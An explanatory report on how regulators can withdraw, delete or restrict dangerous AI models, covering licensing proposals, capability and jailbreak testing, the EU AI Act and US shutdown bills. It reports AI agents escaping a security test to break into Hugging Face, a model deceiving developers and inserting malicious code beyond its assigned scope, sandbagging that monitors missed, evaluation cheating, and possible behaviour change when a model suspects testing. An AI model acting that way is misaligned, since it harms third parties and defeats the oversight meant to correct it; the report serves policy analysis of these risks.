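# Withdrawing, deleting and restricting dangerous AI systems: regulatory sanctions and licences for certified users

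## What it means to withdraw, delete or restrict an AI system

A government that judges an AI system dangerous can order it withdrawn from the market or destroyed, or allow only certified people and organisations to use it. Governments have long used all three sanctions in other fields. Regulators recall medicines, states destroy chemical weapons under inspection, and farmers need a certificate to spray certain pesticides. An AI model differs from those goods because it is a computer file, which anyone who holds it can copy for almost nothing. What a government can do about a dangerous model therefore depends largely on who has a copy.

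In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend two of its models. By August, according to the policy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act already provides for withdrawal and recall.

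### Weights, copies and safeguards

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them through training, which adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Lawyers at the barristers' chambers 3PB argue that weights count as "technology" under UK export control law, because they contain the information necessary to use or reproduce what the model does.

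*Keep the Future Human*, an essay on controlling advanced AI, contrasts software, which crosses borders easily and which its holder can modify at once, with chips, which are physical goods that someone has to make and ship. Some proposals therefore license computing power instead of models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, notes in *Frontier AI Regulation* that frontier models are harder to train than to use. Far more people could misuse such a model than could build one, and a rule that stops outsiders from training models does not stop them from using weights they already have.

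Many developers keep their models' weights on their own computers. A customer sends a request over the internet, the company runs the model, and only the answer goes back. Researchers call this structured access. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the research group fast.ai, gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered to the public through a tightly controlled text interface. The essay argues against the practice, warning that if regulation makes it the only lawful way to reach the best models, a few companies will control those models and could shape what everyone else reads and believes. This is a serious drawback, and it arises because one company controls access to the model, which also makes the model easy to withdraw. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download.

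A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and out, and have staff watch for abuse. Users get past these safeguards with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. GovAI says that refusal built into the model itself can be circumvented, and points out that whether a request is harmful or beneficial often depends on context the company cannot see. *The AI regulator's toolbox*, a survey of policy ideas, gives the example of a model that completes people's emails, which doesn't need information on how to launch a cyberattack, whereas a model for security researchers might. Certifying users is one way to supply some of the missing context.

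When a user finds a jailbreak in a hosted model, the company can change the filter or close the user's account. Neither remedy works once the weights are on someone else's machine, where the holder can run the model without filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

### What each sanction does

Withdrawal stops the supply of a system to new users, while recall takes back or disables a system that users already have. The distinction comes from physical products. It almost disappears for a hosted model, because a company that shuts down its service cuts off new and existing customers together. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that Anthropic could comply with the June suspension only by revoking access altogether. The distinction is sharp for downloaded weights, because a website can take down the file in minutes, but a recall would need the cooperation of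 everyone who had downloaded it.

Deletion means destroying the weights and every copy of them. A withdrawn model stays on the company's disks, so a thief can steal it or the company can bring it back once the order lapses. Complete deletion prevents both, but it also destroys the evidence and ends any legitimate use of the model.

A model restricted to certified users stays in operation, but only people or organisations that have passed a check can use it. Somebody has to control users' access to the weights to carry out that check, so structured access is close to a precondition for this kind of restriction.

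An order also has to specify what it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, notes that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding. It adds that the systems' capabilities and risks come partly from the scaffolding and the computing power behind it. An order against one product may leave the model inside it available to others, while an order to destroy the model's weights disables every product built on them, including harmless ones.

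### Developer licences and user licences

"AI licensing" can refer to a developer licence, which is permission to train or release a model, or a user licence, which is permission for a named person or organisation to use a restricted model. The law on cars similarly requires manufacturers to get approval for a vehicle and motorists to hold a driving licence.

Most AI licensing proposals apply to developers. *The AI regulator's toolbox* defines licensing as a framework that requires organisations to get official permission before they train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds. Licensing users has had fewer advocates, though *The AI Driver's Licence* calls for people to complete minimal technical and ethical training before they use advanced systems.

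A developer licence can prevent a dangerous model from being built, and the regulator has only a few companies to deal with. But it usually depends on a threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that such thresholds may soon be out of date. It also doesn't determine who may use the model once the developer is licensed. A user licence does, but it requires checking far more people and stops working once the weights are in circulation.

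### The main licensing proposals

**Permission to train (July 2023).** Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed training licences among other ways to manage the most capable models. Co-author Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), then drew up a flow chart of how such rules could fit together. CSER announced the chart on 20 July in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023). Avin (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, called the chart a first draft and his own opinionated take.

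Avin's chart *AI Regulation* begins with a developer who wants to train a new large model. The company that rents out the computing power must check who its customers are, and it turns away any developer on a sanctions list. Training a model in the "very high" risk category is a serious crime. Training a high-risk model requires a licence from a national regulator or approval through a recognised peer-review process. The developer then trains a small version, submits it to outside evaluators, and scales up in steps, with further evaluations along the way. If unexpected dangerous behaviour appears, the developer must stop, report to the regulator and publish a warning modelled on cybersecurity alerts. Before release, experts try to make the model behave harmfully, and members of the public give their views on its risks and benefits. If the model passes, the developer releases it gradually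 through a channel such as a monitored API, which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers.

After some years of exclusive use, a period that Avin modelled on drug patents, an outside auditor examines the model again. If it seems safe, the developer or someone else releases it as open source. If it seems dangerous, ownership passes to a national body or an international consortium that can operate it safely. No step in the chart calls for destroying a model, even a dangerous one. The open release is the weak point, because nobody can recall a model that the auditor wrongly judged safe.

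Users need no licence under this plan, which affects them only through API monitoring. Avin listed malicious use by unknown, well-resourced actors among the threats he had not addressed. He also marked the licences and the law creating a national regulator as "not started".

On 8 September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation. Its text, published by the US Senate, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. WIRED, in *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023),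 took this to mean that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4.

The senators' framework included no power to recall or delete a model. Its sanctions were enforcement by the oversight body and lawsuits by people whom a model had harmed, and it implied that a licence could be refused. Users would have needed no permission, and would have gained rights such as being told when they are dealing with an AI. The closest the framework came to restricting users was its proposal to use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries, which would have limited access by nationality rather than competence.

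Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the framework as not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). A more recent draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, relies on reporting duties, outside audits and civil penalties, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust US regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, though an administration might achieve some of its goals through export rules and other existing powers.

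**ControlAI's three licences (2025).** ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than humanity, which it regards as an extinction risk. It put its licensing scheme to the White House science office in March 2025, in ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), and set out much the same scheme in policy briefs for several audiences. The scheme has three tiers:

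- A training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) to train. Anderljung and colleagues had tentatively suggested a threshold ten times higher.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 such operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers. A facility of exactly that size would need about three years at full capacity to reach the training threshold, so this tier also covers sites too small to train a frontier model quickly.
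- An application licence for developers who build products on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic where the product adds no significant capability.

ControlAI's brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make certain capabilities illegal in AI systems of any size, including escaping from a designated environment and improving other AI systems. In the international version, a regulator could respond to a breach by moving to "take away their licenses, delete their AI systems, and even criminally pursue them". These are the harshest sanctions in any of these proposals, and ControlAI does not explain how the regulator would find every copy of a system. The versions written for American and British lawmakers do not include the power to delete systems, but an expert board could order a shutdown.

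The application licence binds the firm that builds an application, such as a medical chatbot, but not its users, such as the doctor who consults it. The US version goes a little further by requiring the firm to declare the purpose and sector for which it wants the model.

ControlAI still lists licensing among its policies, but its 2026 draft for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, contains no licences. The Home Secretary could order a developer to suspend an activity, and in an emergency could do so for up to six months at a time even if the developer had broken no rule. When sentencing someone for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would have to order the forfeiture and destruction of the relevant weights, including "any copy, derivative, or backup", unless investigators need them as evidence. Leaving deletion to a court rather than a regulator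 gives the developer a trial first, but it also delays the destruction.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. The government will not back it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), and private members' bills very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

### One model, held in three ways

Suppose a regulator decides that a model is too dangerous for general use. The company that made it might run it only on its own servers. It might have licensed the weights to 50 organisations that each run a copy on their own machines. Or it might have published the weights for anyone to download.

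| Sanction | One company's servers | Copies at 50 organisations | Published for download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The company closes the service | The company issues no more copies | Websites remove the file, but holders can repost it |
| Recall | Closing the service also cuts off existing users | Possible, with an order to each of the 50; some may be abroad | Not possible: nobody has a list of the holders |
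| Deletion | Possible; inspectors have one company's systems and backups to search | Possible, if all 51 holders comply and none has made a further copy | Possible only for the copies that the regulator can find |
| Certified users only | The company checks each customer before granting access | Each organisation has to check its own staff | The law can forbid uncertified use, but no one can block it |

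If one of the 50 organisations leaks its copy, the model moves into the last column for everybody, whatever the other 49 do.

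## How a regulator can tell that a system is dangerous

An inspector can't find the dangerous part of a "dangerously coded AI" by reading its program code, which is fairly short and mostly tells the computer how to do arithmetic with the model's weights. Much the same code can run a model that can break into a bank and one that can't. The difference lies in the weights, which training produces and no programmer writes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are developing ways to read a model's abilities and aims from its internal computations, but Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, judge the field too immature to settle the questions regulators ask. A regulator therefore has to infer danger from the size of the training run, tests of what the model can do, failures of its safeguards, or harm it has already caused.

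### Training compute

Developers can estimate in advance how many arithmetic operations a training run will take. The rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the 10^25 at which ControlAI would require a licence. The developer normally reports the figure, and a cloud provider can compare it with the computing time it sold.

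Regulators can apply this trigger before the model exists, which helps explain why legislators write it into bills. However, it measures the compute used to train a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported the company's own test of both models on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, V8. Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, though Sol costs customers a quarter as much per token. If Sol also took less compute to train, as its price suggests, a threshold set between the two would have covered Astra but not Sol, despite their similar hacking ability.

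A count of training operations also leaves out the computation that a model uses while it works. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the effect of this computation with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI found that models kept getting further as it let them use more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt.

### Measured capability

A capability test gives the model a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and records whether it succeeds. Developers run many of these tests on their own models and decide which results count as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a High level and above it a Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

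- Without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (that is, well-defended) critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at its High level. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

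OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known V8 flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

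OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real software in a laboratory without giving it advice. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

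Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra is Critical depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI decides both. It chose the cautious reading here, but a company under commercial pressure could choose the less cautious one without breaking its own rules.

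Other developers' policies leave similar room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The study scored only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

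Governments can run their own tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for a GPT-6.2 Astra run.

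AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. Outside researchers cannot check the US's classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 in the same way.

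A capability test can overstate a model's ability if the model recalls published answers or cheats, and AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A test can also understate ability if the tester gives the model too little time or too few tokens. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have cut off at least half the runs long before they finished.

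Refusals can also make a test understate a model's abilities. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one or do the whole job without people. One of the tests for High has 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with a warning line at 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a jailbreak might get the model to answer. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and below Critical because Astra did not reach the warning line on any of the four current tests for that level.

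### Failed safeguards

A very capable model may still be safe to offer if its safeguards work. To test them, testers known as red teams try to jailbreak the model and count how often it gives harmful help. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker can keep trying even when a system refuses 91.5% of harmful requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the public version of Astra has further filters and monitoring behind the refusals. Still, a regulator should ask how long the safeguards withstand a persistent attacker, as well as how often they stop a single prompt.

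Testers can also underestimate a weakness they have found. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers couldn't use them, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI later combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

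The result of a jailbreak test applies only to the version tested. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals. A company can strengthen a hosted model in this way within days, so a failed safeguard is a better reason to suspend a model than to destroy it. Such a finding is also easy to dispute, as happened with a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, because people can disagree about whether the help obtained was dangerous.

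### Incidents

Incidents are the most concrete evidence that a system is dangerous, but they come after some of the harm. Companies, victims and governments report them. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, disclosed a break-in by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its security tests. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for urgent work on its safeguards: the incident and early evidence about the abilities of Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. An incident can therefore justify controls on a whole class of models, including those that were not involved.

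It is often hard to tell whether the model or its operator was at fault. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI had connected the agents to the internet, and OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use the connection. AISI regards this lack of instructions as a possible contributing cause, so a regulator that suspended Mythos 5 might have addressed only part of the problem.

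Counts of incidents are even less reliable. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents and hazards with summaries written by AI. One entry, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), combines a complaint that Astra gave too little credit to earlier mathematicians with a warning about its hacking abilities. Anyone who only counted entries would give a dispute over citations the same weight as a break-in.

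### Why one ability serves defenders and attackers

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in software before they can repair or exploit it. AISI asked several models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One of them used less than £150 of tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it took skills similar to those that AISI's simulated attacks measure. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for the developers of both.

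A model that scores highly on a hacking test could be valuable to defenders as well as dangerous in the hands of criminals. Safeguards that block criminals also hinder defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that its restrictions on the GPT-6.2 models limit legitimate security research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

### What behavioural tests cannot establish

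All the tests described so far are behavioural, meaning that the tester gives the model a task and watches what it does. They are good at proving that an ability exists, since a model that breaks into a network has shown it can, but much worse at proving that an ability or aim is absent. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model which hides an aim during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. More behavioural tests don't solve this problem.

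AISI studied what Astra tends to do when nobody has asked for an attack. It gave the model security tasks in a simulated internet, with the filters against cyberattacks turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into shared projects outside its assignment. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Some complete attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt this outside a simulation, but it can't say how often, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were fake and behaved differently. The same doubt would have applied if Astra had attacked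 nothing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose and conceal it, the company's monitors mostly failed to notice.

Examining a model's internal activity might help a regulator detect deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors applied to this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers had access to the weights and to prepared examples of deception, which outside evaluators usually lack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that more time and deeper access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, though deeper access also gives more people the chance to leak a company's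 secrets.

### Why most flagged models may be harmless

Suppose that a regulator assesses 50 models, of which 2 are dangerous. Its test has a sensitivity of 90%, which means that it flags 90% of dangerous models, and a false-positive rate of 10%, which means that it also flags 10% of harmless ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
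| Passed | 0.2 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| All models | 2 | 48 | 50 |

Only 1.8 of the 6.6 flagged models, about 27%, are dangerous. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless models are so much more common that the tenth it wrongly flags outnumber the dangerous ones. There is also a 19% chance that at least one dangerous model passes, if the test's errors are independent.

If the regulator suspends every flagged model, it will stop about 2.7 harmless models (4.8 ÷ 1.8) for every dangerous one. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if the harm it prevents in a dangerous case is more than 2.7 times the cost of suspending a harmless model. A model that could help someone cut off a country's electricity would easily meet this condition, since suspending a harmless model would cost a few weeks' business.

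Deletion is harder to justify than suspension. If the regulator is mistaken, deletion destroys a model that the developer may have spent a fortune to train and that its customers may depend on. Its only added benefit is to prevent harm that a suspension would not, such as harm from a thief taking the weights from storage. When the evidence is wrong nearly three times out of four, deletion will rarely be justified.

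A suspension also gives the regulator time to test the flagged models again. If the second test were independent of the first and had the same error rates, on average 1.62 dangerous and 0.48 harmless models would fail both, and the share that are dangerous would rise to 77%. Two behavioural tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that hides an ability in one may hide it in the other. The second test should therefore use a different method, such as inspecting the model's internal activity, which is possible only if somebody still has the weights.

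## Orders to withdraw, recall or shut down a system

Even with evidence that a system is dangerous, a government can stop it only under a law that specifies which official may act, on what finding and for how long. The European Union has such a law. At the start of December 2026, the US Congress had several bills and a draft from Anthropic before it, but had passed none of them.

### The EU's product-safety procedure

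The *EU AI Act* (2024) borrows many of its mechanisms from product-safety law. Article 3 makes the usual distinction between withdrawal and recall but defines both by their aim, whether or not the measure succeeds. If a regulator told every business that had downloaded a system to delete it, that would count as a recall even if most ignored the instruction.

Article 79 sets out what a national regulator does about a risky system:

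1. The market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules in its country, needs sufficient reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company normally gets at least 10 working days to comment beforehand, but the authority can skip this in an emergency and hear the company afterwards.
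3. If the company does too little, the authority itself bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country, and notifies the European Commission and the other member states.
4. The Commission and the other states have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other states must restrict the system too. If somebody does, the Commission has six months to decide who is right.

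The second step takes 25 working days, or five weeks, with the shortest period for comment and the longest for compliance. The evaluation before it has no deadline.

The authority decides whether a system breaks the rules, which is different from deciding whether it is dangerous. Article 82 partly addresses this by letting the authority act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people. But "high-risk" is a legal category defined largely by uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it may not include a general chatbot that can write malware.

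A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that the EU AI Act prohibits, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties.

The Act does not apply to military systems, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 79 would therefore probably not have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or come under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

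### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from the products built on them. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that the provider meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could first use this power on 2 August 2026.

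Article 93 sets a looser condition for withdrawal and recall than for steps to reduce a risk, even though withdrawal and recall are harsher. The Commission can request steps to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm across the EU. A request for withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a milder measure, though this isn't explicit in the text. It is also uncertain what the provider of an open-weight model would have to do in a recall, because Article 3 defines recall for systems and not for models.

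The provider normally has the same 10 working days to comment. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. If the provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A 3% fine is about eleven days' revenue, and a company with a very profitable model might prefer to pay it than comply.

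It is unclear whether the Commission or any national authority has yet used these powers to take a system off the market. In Europe's best-known cases, Italy's regulator blocked chatbots under data-protection law.

### What Italy's blocks achieved

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. In April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI published clearer privacy information, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

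The order took effect within days and led OpenAI to make real changes to the service, mainly because the company ran the model on its own servers and wanted the Italian market. But it did not keep determined Italians away from ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time. A national block works well for bargaining with a company but does little to keep a dangerous ability from people who want it.

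In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

Ten days before the order, however, DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and anyone in Italy could still download them. This didn't matter much for privacy, since a person who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. But the order would have been nearly useless if the Garante had been worried about what R1 could do.

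### American bills to suspend a model before it does harm

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) contains the most detailed shutdown power before Congress. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of such a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

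A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve at least one of the following:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
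- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" is the most contestable word in the bill, which defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk must be present but the disaster can be some way off. A Secretary could argue that any released model able to help a novice spread a pathogen poses a present risk, even if nobody is likely to try soon. Others read the test more narrowly. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. For instance, developers would have to report a theft of weights even if nobody had come to harm,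 but the theft alone would not justify an order. The courts would have to choose between these readings, and the bill sets no minimum probability.

The procedure under the FRONTIER Act begins with a provisional order. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, and the Secretary can't issue a second one on the same facts.

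To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must publish a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must lift an order once the risk has passed or the developer has met the conditions stated in it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A wilful violation can be punished with ten years in prison.

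An order could restrict a model without shutting it down completely, by applying only to certain people, purposes or means of access, or only until the developer adds particular safeguards. For example, Commerce could cut off public access but leave the model available to hospitals and security teams.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them. To prevent that, Commerce would have to act before the weights were published, which the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment seems to allow. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, expressly counts an open-source release as deployment.

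The FRONTIER Act would also prevent the rest of the government, including the President, from restricting a frontier model in any other way because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an improvised measure, such as another export-control directive like the one from June 2026. But the clause applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial reason for the measure, so an administration could try to avoid the clause by citing a lesser threat to national security.

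The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Rep. Lori Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office says this was aimed at frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to a summary that Trahan released on 19 November, the new bill would let stricter state laws stand, but its text was still not out a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

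*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The reported changes concern state law, audits and incident reports, not the emergency orders.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, according to a Politico report of 16 October summarised in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures, but Anthropic's draft requires that the risk come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's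 control, so it leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons.

It is also narrower than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to be able to block high-risk deployments in four areas, including autonomous self-improvement.

Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce. The labs could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Only a federal judge in the District of Columbia could order the model suspended, and Commerce would have to request the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

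### Shutting a model down after an incident

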